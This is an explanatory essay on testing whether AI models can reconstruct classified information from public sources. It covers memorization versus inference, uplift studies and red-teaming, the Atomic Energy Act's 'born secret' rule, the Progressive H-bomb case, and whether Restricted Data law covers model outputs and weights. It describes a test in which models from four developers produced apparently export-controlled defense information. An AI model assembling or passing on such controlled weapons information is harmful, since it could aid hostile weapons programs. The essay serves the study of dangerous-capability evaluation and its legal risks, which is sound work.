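# Testing whether AI can reconstruct classified knowledge from public information

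## What is being tested and why the test is hard

Governments keep some facts secret but leave much related material public, such as budgets, journal articles, procurement notices, photographs and old reports. A large language model is a program trained on more of this kind of text than any one person could read. AI companies and governments want to know whether such a model could do reconstruction, which means combining scattered public facts into something a government has never disclosed. This is harder to test than arithmetic or medical knowledge, mostly because the people who know the right answers are not allowed to reveal them.

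The worry predates ChatGPT. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, described 21 risks and illustrated them with invented exchanges. In one, a user asks for NASA's biggest ongoing security vulnerability, and the model replies with true classified information that it has inferred from many documents. They labelled this risk "anticipated" rather than "observed", meaning that someone still had to establish how likely it was. They suggested that later models might infer military strategies or business secrets in the same way, but gave no example of a model doing so.

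### Four ways to a right answer

Suppose a ministry has not announced the date of a minister's visit to a small town, and someone asks a model for it. The model could *repeat a leaked secret* if a clerk once posted the date online without permission and the post ended up in the training text. It could *find a published date* if the town's hotel association printed it in a newsletter few people read. It could *reconstruct* the date from road closures, a gap in the minister's diary and a notice about school hours, none of which mentions a visit. Or it could *discover* something nobody knew, not even the ministry, such as a clash between the visit and the town's annual fair.

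A model may answer "12 May" because the date was leaked, because a newsletter printed it, or because the model inferred it, and a grader who has only an answer key will mark the answer correct in every case. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) contains a small formal example of this problem. In it, a worked solution consists of reasoning, which is either valid or flawed, and a final answer, which is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are twenty possible solutions. A judge who reads only the digit can sort them into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution, and no marking scheme based only on the digit, however long, can separate the two. Similarly, a grader who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether a model reconstructed a secret or remembered it. Asking the model to show its steps helps somewhat, but a model that has the date in its training text could also write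 a plausible derivation for it.

Much of a model's apparent skill can come from memorization. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which a question-answering model called T5-11B scored 44.7 on a test of exact answers, but only 22.0 after the experimenters removed every question it could have answered by copying from its training set. Truong, Wang and colleagues write more generally that developers may have trained their models on the benchmarks (public sets of test questions) used to evaluate them, which inflates the scores. An evaluator can search the training data for a harmless fact, but searching for a classified one is delicate because someone has to type it into a system that holds public text.

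The remedy also depends on whether the model repeated leaked text or inferred the secret from public information. Writing about private data, Weidinger and colleagues traced leaks to the model's role as a "storage device" for its training text, and argued that correct inference has an entirely different root cause. Better redaction can remove a leaked document, but it does much less to prevent a reconstruction from facts that are each lawful and harmless on their own.

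It can also be hard to tell whether an AI has reconstructed a secret or discovered something new, and only those who keep the secret can know for sure. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods. The findings look like discoveries, but they may not be new, because anyone can study the mathematics involved and the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking service, works in secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, notes that some of the agency's best tools have long been highly classified. If an agency had already found the same weaknesses and kept them secret, the companies would have reproduced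 a state secret, and no outsider could have told. The best public evidence against this is the word of one official, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

### The terms of secrecy and of testing

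American presidents usually set the rules for classified information by executive order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, these orders typically set out who may classify information, at what levels, who may see it, and how and when it is declassified. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels according to the harm an official could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources, cryptology and the vulnerabilities of installations, and it must be owned by, controlled by, or produced by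 or for the government. Officials may sometimes classify a collection of items that are individually harmless. A separate statute governs nuclear weapons data.

A clearance is official permission, after a background check, to see classified information up to a given level. To read a particular file, the holder must also have a *need to know*, which is a judgment that their work requires that information. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who plans ship repairs, for example, would not qualify to read satellite files. Cleared experts therefore don't all know the same secrets, and a test that covers several secret programs may need a different grader for each.

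Red-teaming means having experts try to make a system behave harmfully. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes these exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and says their reports rarely measure what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. Testing whether AI can reconstruct classified knowledge is harder still, because a red-teamer who does not know the secret cannot tell when the system has produced it.

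Testers call the missing comparison uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the most common definition as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. To measure it, researchers typically compare a group given the model with a group given only the web. Results vary widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies on dangerous subjects, and its biology entries include a 2024 trial with 15 red-team cells that found no significant uplift (p = 0.64) and a 2026 study of 57 novices whose accuracy rose 4.16-fold with AI help. The two studies used different participants and tasks, and models improved in the two years between them, so neither result transfers to a new question. For reconstruction, the baseline would be a competent researcher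 with a search engine and plenty of time.

### Four obstacles

An easier version of the test already exists in science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, notes that AI "co-scientists" can rediscover findings that human researchers have made but not yet published. Those researchers can compare the model's answer with their own and tell everyone how close it came. An official who holds a classified fact can make the same comparison but can say very little about the result.

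The answer key for a test about government secrets is itself classified. An AI company's uncleared staff cannot write it, keep it on their ordinary systems or give it to a university panel to mark answers with. They also cannot be sure they are asking the right questions, because a list of what a government most wants to protect is sensitive too. They can use stand-in tests built from harmless or public facts, but then they have to argue that performance on those facts predicts performance on real secrets, and they cannot check that themselves.

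Confirming a correct guess discloses the secret, because it puts a government's authority behind what was one claim among many on the internet. Denials also give information. If there are two candidate answers, denying one reveals the other. Officials are not free to speak even after a leak, because under the Obama administration's order an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify anything. According to Martin, Whitehouse declined in his briefing to identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, but he did say that the algorithms were in current use and that the matter was "not in the same ballpark" as research Anthropic had published that Monday. Both remarks were useful to worried readers, but they also narrowed the possibilities for anyone trying to work out the rest.

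A correct answer may also be controlled as soon as the model produces it, so a tester who used only public documents can end up with a page they are not allowed to email to a colleague. Executive Order 13526 covers information produced "by or for" the government, which puts a test under government contract in a different position from a private user's query. When contractors or grantees originate something they believe requires classification, they must protect it accordingly and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

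The NSA may extend such controls to findings that private companies make independently. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed sources who said the agency was considering mandatory clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and wanted to consider getting a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, and noted that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

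Even from a bare score, a hostile intelligence service can learn whether public sources suffice and assembling them is worth the money, or whether to spend its budget elsewhere. In the neighboring fields of chemical and biological risk, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that testers already report their results in varying detail or withhold them entirely as too sensitive. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the US administration had told a testing body affiliated with the Commerce Department to stop publishing on what leading models can do.

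If test results are kept secret, outsiders must take them on trust. Truong and colleagues see the same trade-off in ordinary AI testing, where a private benchmark keeps the questions out of training data but gives outsiders less reason to believe the score. The trade-off is sharper when the tester is an intelligence agency. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that it is not clear why it keeps this scrutiny hidden. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a group of Democratic senators proposed a compromise in August 2026. They wanted a public framework for reviewing models and an unclassified reply to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary. That could settle who tests the models and by what criteria, but it would not make the scores safer to publish.

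### Twenty answers, four of them right

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 20 questions about ministers' unannounced travel plans. It sounds equally sure of every answer, and four are right.

An uncleared reader who sees the 20 answers cannot tell which are correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even leading models give confident wrong answers at significant rates, so an answer's tone is not a reliable guide. If the reader also learns that four answers are correct, each has a one-in-five chance of being right, but there are 4,845 ways to pick four answers out of 20, so the total alone does not expose any particular trip. However, a reader who can check the answers by other means, such as watching railway stations, would learn from the total that the 20 leads are probably worth checking.

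A more detailed score reveals far more. Suppose the questions covered four ministries, with five questions each, and an official reported four correct answers for one ministry and none for the others. The reader could rule out 15 answers, and each of the remaining five would have an 80 percent chance of being right. The number of possible combinations of correct answers would fall from 4,845 to five, even though the official had not confirmed any individual answer.

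The cleared grader knows which four answers are right, but not whether they show that the model can reconstruct secrets. If each question had five equally plausible answers, blind guessing would get four out of 20 right on average, so the score would show nothing. If each had a hundred, guessing would do this well only about once in 23,000 attempts. After ruling out luck, the grader must check whether the four dates had already appeared in a leaked email or an obscure newsletter, which requires access to the training data as well as the secrets. Need-to-know rules also make the grading less reliable, because one of the 16 answers marked wrong may be true of a trip that this grader isn't permitted to know about.

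The public learns only what the government chooses to release, which may be the score, a statement that officials tested the model, or nothing. A citizen told only that the model scored "four out of 20" cannot tell whether it guessed the right answers, recalled them, or reconstructed them. The score also lacks a baseline, such as the number of dates researchers could have found with a search engine in the same afternoon. If they would also have found four, the model has added nothing to what they could already do. Its four right answers matter a good deal, despite the 16 wrong ones, if the researchers would have found none.

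## The law that makes nuclear weapons data secret from the start

In 1946 Congress wrote a definition of nuclear weapons data into law, and anything that fits it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Officials call such data "born classified" or "born secret". Most other American secrets become classified only when an authorized official reads a report, concludes that its release would harm the country, and marks it. The automatic rule makes nuclear data the hardest legal case for reconstruction, because a private citizen who has never seen classified material can produce something they have no right to show anyone.

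### The Atomic Energy Acts

Physicists kept nuclear secrets before any government told them to. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* reports that Leo Szilard and others began urging colleagues in America, Britain and France in 1939 to hold back papers on uranium fission. When they raised the matter with a government committee in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. One paper they withheld reported a measurement on a possible reactor material. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and spent the war relying on a substitute they could never get enough of.

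After the war, Congress had to decide how much nuclear information to control. Senator McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information", but the two proved hard to separate. Members of Congress also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 reinforced their doubts. The final version, which became law that August, covered nearly all nuclear information. It created a category called Restricted Data and put it under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose powers over secrecy now belong to the Department of Energy.

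A second Act replaced the first in 1954 and, with amendments, is still in force. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The 1946 definition covered the same three categories but left out the word "design". Neither definition depends on who thought of the data or whether it would do any harm. A textbook account of how a power station gets electricity from uranium falls within the third category, and teachers can use it only because officials have declassified the subject.

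The 1954 Act made release easier. The 1946 law let the commission publish data only if it could do so without "adversely affecting" the common defense and security. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* (1954) allows publication that can be done "without undue risk", and it requires officials to keep the whole category under continuous review. Suppose a fact would help a foreign weapons program very slightly and the electricity industry a great deal. On a strict reading, the 1946 test required keeping it secret, while the 1954 test lets an official decide that the risk is worth taking. Quist notes that Congress intended the change to make more information public.

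Data can also leave the category without becoming public. The Energy and Defense Departments may jointly move information that mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons into a class called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still secret, but the armed forces can protect it much as they protect their other secrets. Information about foreign nuclear programs can move in a similar way, by agreement with the Director of National Intelligence. Officials can later return either kind to the Restricted Data category.

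Congress has required a security clearance for access to Restricted Data from the beginning. For government employees and contractors, officials must also find that access "will not endanger the common defense and security". Before 1954, private companies rarely got access except for defense work. The commission then widened access slightly. It created a limited "L" clearance for Confidential data, below the full "Q" clearance, and from April 1955 it issued permits to businesses that needed restricted information for civil uses of atomic energy.

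### How ordinary classification differs

The classification system rests almost entirely on presidential orders. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification* (2026), calls nuclear weapons information the most notable exception. Under Obama's Executive Order 13526, information becomes classified only when an authorized official decides that it should be, and the official can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The official should leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*.

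An official therefore has to decide to classify information before it becomes an ordinary secret, and the government can count those decisions. According to Harper, there were 58,501 original classification decisions in fiscal 2017, the last year for which the oversight office reported numbers. Nobody could make a similar count for Restricted Data, because data can enter the category without any official knowing about it.

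The ownership condition matters most for reconstruction. Suppose an engineer with no government ties works out the range of a secret radar from published photographs. The Air Force's file on the radar stays classified, but the government did not produce the engineer's notebook and does not own or control it, so no official can classify it under the order. Other laws, including the Espionage Act, might still apply to what the engineer does with it. If the notebook held weapons data within the 1954 definition, the statute would apply despite the notebook's private origin. Quist points out the odd result that a person could originate Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it, for lack of a clearance or a need to know.

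Documents containing Restricted Data also never become public automatically, whereas ordinary secrets can have a set expiry date.

### What the regulation adds for private data

The Department of Energy first codified its rules for Restricted Data in 1998, as Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and rewrote them in 2018. The current text, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), presumes that new information fitting the statutory definition is Restricted Data until the department's Director of Classification makes a determination. To classify it, the director must find that it fits the definition and that its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. The director considers, among other things, whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would damage the classification system's credibility, and whether publication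 would benefit public discussion. If there is significant doubt, the director can't classify the information.

This rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that the data is secret from birth. Quist objected to a similar rule in the 1998 version. He argued that if the statute itself makes data secret, officials cannot choose whether to classify it. They can only recognize that it fits the definition, or declassify it. He doubted that the Act gives the classification director the discretion that the regulation assumes. The regulation is less strict than the doctrine, and it is unclear whether the department had the authority to make it so.

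The department's rules also allow only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine that information private people generate without a government contract is Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and can't delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details. Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, traces these conditions to public interest groups that had objected to the whole concept of "privately generated Restricted Data".

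In 2001, the Secretary of Energy used this power to classify "certain elements" of a privately developed laser process for enriching uranium as Restricted Data. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing the process since 1992, and the American company USEC bought rights to develop it in 1996. The official notice, Federal Register (2001), confirms the classification of these elements but does not identify them. Quist dates the decision to June 26, the day the notice was published, but an official had signed it a week earlier.

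The Energy Department's director of classification has recalled at least one other case like SILEX, involving a different laser technology. Writers have sometimes called SILEX the only such case, and Secrecy News printed a correction after doing so. SILEX is a weak test of the law because nobody fought the classification. A department official described the process to Secrecy News as "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest the result. Unlike a magazine writer, a company that hopes to sell enrichment technology needs the government's goodwill, and secrecy may suit it commercially.

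It is also unclear whether the Secretary's signature would be needed for reconstructed information. The SILEX developers had made something new, but a person who reconstructs a secret arrives at a fact the government already holds. The regulation defines information as facts, apart from the paper they are on, so officials could argue that the fact was Restricted Data all along and needs no new determination. A defendant could answer that the regulation covers information "privately generated by persons in the United States", which describes what they did. No court appears to have chosen between these readings.

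Two other provisions affect anyone who checks guesses. As with ordinary secrets, a leak does not by itself declassify Restricted Data, but if the leak is credible enough, the department must consider releasing the information. People with access also may not confirm or expand on the accuracy of possible Restricted Data they see in open literature.

Part 1045 may not be permanent. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (May 2026) would have given it and other rules on classified information a conditional expiry date five years away. The department withdrew the measure in July after adverse comments but left an identical proposal pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 lapsed, the statutory definition would remain in force, but the department's own limits on using that definition, including the requirement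 of the Secretary's signature, would end.

### The offense of passing it on

Congress made it a crime to communicate Restricted Data, not to think of it, and graded the offense by state of mind. The more serious offense requires an intent to injure the United States or to give an advantage to a foreign nation. The lesser one, which Judge Robert Warren quoted in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), requires only "reason to believe" that someone will use the data in that way. A writer who wants to help the country can still commit the lesser offense if a reasonable person with the same facts would have realized that a foreign government could benefit.

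The Act also lets the government ask a court to forbid a disclosure before any offense has happened. American courts presume that such an order, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional, and they are extremely reluctant to grant one against the press. The Supreme Court refused one in 1971, when the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War.

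For three decades the government rarely needed to test this power. In March 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. According to Quist, the magazine agreed and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 finished copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on uranium enrichment when the commission asked them to. A small political magazine in Wisconsin was the one private party that refused and that the government then took to court.

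### United States v. Progressive

Howard Morland was a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons. Like John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who had written about bomb design a few years earlier, he had no security clearance. He read published material, visited weapons plants and interviewed scientists and officials. By the end of February 1979 he had finished an article for *The Progressive* called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". He and his editors believed that secrecy kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and they wanted to show how little it achieved.

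On February 27 the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the article to the Department of Energy with a letter asking it to verify the technical accuracy. The department's director of classification and an assistant secretary concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On March 1 its general counsel telephoned the magazine to say that publication would injure the United States, which made it hard for the editors to argue later that they had no reason to believe it would. Officials met with the editors the next day and offered to help rewrite the secret portions. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the editor, Erwin Knoll, told them he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background had so easily penetrated what might be the country's most important secret. The magazine declined the offer, the government sued on March 8, and Warren issued a temporary restraining order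 on March 9.

The magazine's lawyers argued that the article contained only what any diligent person could find, and that other nations already had the information or could get it. The government replied that the article had a core of information that nobody had ever published. It also argued that even public facts can become secret once a writer has drawn them together, if the result threatens immediate, direct and irreparable harm. On this view, the danger lay in explaining certain concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

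Bethe, whose article the commission had cut in 1950, gave evidence for the government that the public literature did not contain the concepts in Morland's manuscript. He also said he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programs knew them. An expert for the magazine had used one of Bethe's articles as a source. Warren read the affidavits from both sides and considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him, but decided that this would only add more opinions.

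On March 26 Warren ruled for the government. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, so his decision did not depend on the combination argument alone. But he took that argument seriously, writing that even if some of the information was public, the author had needed skill to separate what was relevant from what was not, and to ask good questions or guess well. He gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren thought the law could take account of the fact that an able and persistent person can get further with public material than others can.

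He thought the article could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and get the hydrogen bomb sooner. Only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test. He said the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would also need large industry and many scientists.

Warren also explained why the Pentagon Papers ruling did not settle the matter. Those papers were historical, he wrote, and the government had given no convincing reason why they threatened security beyond some embarrassment, but in this case Congress had passed a specific statute. The Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that a government might keep reports of wartime troop movements out of the newspapers, and Warren compared the article to such reports. He rejected the claim that the statute was vague or too broad, and held that to "communicate" data includes printing it in a magazine.

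The judge based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He saw no plausible reason why citizens needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The judge was plainly uncomfortable with the result. He knew of no American court that had ever restrained a publication in this way. He first offered both sides an alternative, in which five mediators with clearances would have ten days to work through the disputed passages. The panel would include two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. If either side declined, he would issue the injunction, and he issued it that same day. The injunction covered an article that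 Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* described as 3,350 words long, though the government objected only to parts of it.

The injunction also limited what Knoll could say in public. In a June 1979 recording archived by the Minnesota broadcaster MPR (1979), he said he could not discuss the article's contents, or confirm or deny other published material that might give a clue to them. A Milwaukee newspaper had sent a reporter to public libraries to research the subject, and Knoll could not comment on the reporter's findings. These limits made it hard for the magazine to explain to the public what the case was about.

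The government won, but by suing it also revealed that a writer without a clearance had found something real. Warren wrote in his published findings that the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature. This is the problem of confirmation again, because a court can hardly find that a guess endangers the nation without also showing that the guess is accurate.

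No appeals court ruled on the case. Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship* recounts that several other publications printed their own stories about the hydrogen bomb while the appeal was pending. Quist writes that once essentially the same information had appeared elsewhere, the government dropped the suit and the injunction ended. *The Progressive* then ran Morland's article.

### For and against the doctrine

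The best reason for making data secret from birth is that a decision to classify it may come too late. A chemist or physicist could post a dangerous discovery the day after making it, before any official has heard of it. The wartime reactor measurement, for example, came from university scientists and looked like basic research, but publishing it could have changed the German program. Under a system like Executive Order 13526, no official could have classified it unless the government owned or controlled it. Those scientists chose not to publish, but a statute also applies to scientists who are less careful than Szilard.

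Warren's argument about irreversible harm also supports the doctrine, but he compared the worst result of each possible mistake and gave much less attention to how likely each was. If judges reasoned only in that way, the government would win whenever it could describe a large enough catastrophe, and the presumption against prior restraint would mean very little. Warren did make findings about likelihood, including that publication "could materially reduce" the time certain countries needed. But "could" is a low standard for barring publication, and he observed that wise and patriotic experts had reached opposite conclusions on the evidence.

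The free-speech objection extends beyond this ruling. Ordinary secrecy rules mostly bind people who accepted a duty in return for access, but born secrecy also binds people who never agreed to anything, and it covers what they work out for themselves. They may be unable to tell whether their work is classified, because the classification guides are often secret too. If they send the text to the government to ask, as Day did, they may be sued. Knoll also said that the country's security lay in "open, honest, and informed public debate", and that a secrecy system a freelance writer could defeat was giving people false comfort.

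The objection is strongest against the breadth of the definition. The government can justify strict rules for a detailed weapon design much more easily than for "all data" on three very broad subjects. The department concedes this in practice by presuming, under Part 1045, that basic science, civilian reactors and a dozen other areas are unclassified. That presumption makes the system tolerable for most scientists, but it leaves their freedom to speak dependent on a regulation the department can change and on officials' restraint in applying it.

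It is uncertain how far the statute binds private people. Its text plainly covers data they generate, but it does not specify an author, which leaves open whether it covers text written by an AI model. But Warren's order was preliminary. He granted it after finding a reasonable likelihood that the government would win, and he never held a full trial. One district judge's opinion does not bind other judges, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the government may forbid citizens to publish nuclear data they derived from public sources.

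The historical record mainly shows how people respond when the government invokes the law. *Scientific American* destroyed its copies, the four companies ended their research, and the owners of SILEX raised no objection, all without a court ruling on whether they had to comply. The government has won in court once, provisionally, and it dropped that case before a higher court could decide whether it should have won.

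## Whether that law reaches what an AI model writes

No court appears to have decided whether the definition of Restricted Data covers text from an AI model. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers in AI and law, argues that it probably does. They build on the born-secret doctrine and on the *Progressive* case, in which the government claimed that public facts could become dangerous once a writer explained them together. They reason that if a magazine article can contain Restricted Data in that way, so can a model's answer, and they see a "high chance" of liability even when every source behind the answer is public. They think a model that anyone can download may itself be secret if people can extract Restricted Data from it. They also warn that a company's public statements about nuclear risk could count against it in court.

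The *Progressive* ruling is weaker support for the claim about outputs than this suggests, because Judge Warren did not rely on the combination argument alone. His ruling therefore doesn't establish that a new arrangement of published facts is enough for the law to apply.

Export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technical information to foreigners, are a more recent parallel. They exempt published information, but according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the exemption will not always cover a model's answer. The model may combine scattered public facts into guidance that no single source contains, and it gives each answer to one person rather than publishing it.

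### Who communicates, and what they know

Prosecutors can't charge a model with communicating Restricted Data, so they would have to show that a person or company communicated it. When someone questions a commercial chatbot, the obvious candidate is the company whose servers produce and send the answer. Just Security reaches the same conclusion for exports, because the company decides what safeguards to use and who gets access, while the foreign user is only the recipient. A company can be liable under the civil export rules even if a user tricked its model, but offenses under the Atomic Energy Act depend on the defendant's state of mind.

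The law is harder to apply to open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. Once a developer releases them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer, so the developer does not send the answers and may never know about them. If the user keeps an answer private, nobody has communicated it. The government would have to argue that the developer communicated the data earlier, by releasing the weights.

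A model has no state of mind that a court would recognize, so prosecutors would look at what its developer knew. Zhang and Henderson point to the companies' own warnings. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic recalled its prediction that frontier models might pose real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks within two to three years, and wrote that it was now "substantially closer" to them. Zhang and Henderson also read Warren as assuming the editors' "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the article could do harm. On that reading, a developer whose model combined facts in a dangerous new way would have little defense, especially if the developer had predicted something similar.

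The editors, however, had received a much more specific warning when the Energy Department telephoned them about this article. A developer can't learn from a general forecast about nuclear risk that one answer, which no employee has read, contains a secret. The government would have a stronger case against a company that released a model after its testers had found suspicious text. If courts treated general warnings as evidence of guilt, developers would have a reason to publish fewer of them, and perhaps to test less.

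### Wrong answers and model weights

Language models make confident errors, and the Act leaves it unclear whether a false statement about nuclear weapons is "data". The Energy Department's regulation defines information as facts, which suggests that an invented figure isn't Restricted Data. But a mostly wrong answer can contain a correct part, and officials could treat that part as secret, just as they objected to only parts of Morland's article. An uncleared reader can't tell which part is correct. The safe course is to treat any plausible answer as possibly correct, although this would also restrict many false ones.

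The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers describe the work in Just Security, enlisted an expert who had previously analyzed for the State Department whether items fell under its export controls. They put straightforward questions to models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that the export rules would probably control in at least one category of defense articles. The institute has not disclosed which categories it tested. Nobody manufactured anything to check the answers, so the finding is only that they were specific enough for an expert to regard them as controlled, not that they were correct.

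The law is harder to apply to a model's weights than to its answers. Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open model's weights, or perhaps only those that hold the nuclear information, may be secret from the moment training encodes that information. If the developer can stop the model from communicating the information, as a company may do with filters on a closed service, Zhang and Henderson think only the outputs might be secret. The status of the same weights would then depend on who can access them. But Restricted Data is still Restricted Data when it is locked in a safe, so if the weights contain it, a filter doesn't change that, and uncleared engineers who run the service have access to it. A filter makes more sense as a defense to a charge of communicating the data.

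The offense extends to documents, instruments and information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, so prosecutors would have to show that a model's weights incorporate Restricted Data, but not that the weights are themselves Restricted Data. Whether the weights incorporate it depends on how the model arrives at its answer. If the training text included a leaked document and the model can recite it, the weights hold something close to a copy. A model that reconstructs the secret may hold only public facts and a general ability to combine them, as a physicist might, which makes it harder to argue that its weights incorporate Restricted Data. Engineers also usually can't identify which weights produce an answer, so classifying only those weights would rarely be practical.

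Zhang and Henderson make a stronger case that open weights need the most urgent attention, because a developer who releases restricted data in them cannot take it back.

### What the First Amendment protects

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether Congress could license AI models and classify AI research without violating the Constitution, and treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for new legislation. It does not address whether the Act already covers AI outputs, but its conclusions about free speech are relevant to that question.

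Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, probably protects text that a person uses a language model to create, because the speech is the user's and the model is a tool. A user controls a model less closely than an artist controls a paintbrush, but the two don't expect a court to withdraw protection just because the result was unpredictable. They think courts are unlikely to give the model speech rights of its own, noting that corporations have such rights because they consist of people who have them. Listeners also have rights, but Mark and Scher doubt that an audience can turn a machine's output into speech if nobody intended to express anything.

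Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights. Training algorithms probably count as speech, because engineers write them in readable languages, discuss them and teach them to students. Weights are trillions of numbers, which people don't use to explain ideas to each other. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. By their account, a federal appeals court in a 1990s case about an encryption program declined to treat object code as speech because it instructs a machine and not a person. That decision is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

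A revised version of the paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), is more cautious. It says only that the First Amendment "may provide some degree of protection" for algorithms or outputs, and that such protection would not rule out regulation. The research group that hosted the project calls the work a starting point on a subject outside the group's expertise.

The government might still be able to block an AI model's output even if the First Amendment fully protected it. Morland's article was plainly speech, and Warren still stopped its publication. Under the Pentagon Papers test, as Mark and Scher describe it, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They think this is easier to show for nuclear secrets than for AI research, because the government had direct evidence of what the bomb could do.

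The government therefore has its best statutory argument for restricting a model's outputs, but the constitutional objection is also strongest there because an output looks much like a magazine article. Weights have little claim to be speech, but they may not contain Restricted Data at all. Treating the output as the user's speech also makes it harder to say that the company communicated anything, since the user is then both the speaker and the only listener, and the company seems only to have supplied a tool, as a maker of paintbrushes does.

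Recent administrative law makes it riskier to extend the Act to model weights. Mark and Scher explain that in 2022 the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of major economic or political significance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency can now classify AI research, or restrict the release of open models generally, without new legislation. The Energy Department could reply that it was applying an old definition to nuclear data stored in a new form, not regulating AI.

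### An evaluator whose test succeeds

Suppose an evaluator without a security clearance, working at a small nonprofit, gives a model only public material on a restricted subject, and the model answers correctly. The evaluator may then have Restricted Data on their laptop, even though they can't confirm that the answer is right.

Reading the answer is unlikely to be a crime, because the Act's separate offense of acquiring Restricted Data requires an intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, which an honest evaluator lacks. The legal risk comes from passing the answer on, by publishing it, emailing it to a colleague or perhaps storing it where other people can read it. For that offense, it is enough to have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do harm. An evaluator who writes that the answer could help a hostile government has supplied evidence of that belief.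 Asking the Energy Department about the text before sharing it could bring a lawsuit, as it did for *The Progressive*.

Past practice suggests that prosecution is unlikely. According to Mark and Scher, officials often deal with leaks administratively because a trial could reveal more secrets, and prosecutions over leaks of Restricted Data are especially rare. When the authorities arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for passing documents to Israel, including restricted data on nuclear weapons, they charged him with espionage instead. A court order against publication is a more realistic threat because the government can seek one before any offense occurs. Zhang and Henderson write that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs.

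Evaluators would be safer with official guidance, or with a safe harbor, a rule that protects people who follow a set procedure. Zhang and Henderson want the government to define when a model raises these questions and to tell developers how to evaluate the risk. They think private conversations with officials might work for a few large companies, but not for the smaller developers that will reach the same capabilities later. Their proposal implies that they knew of no adequate procedure at the time.

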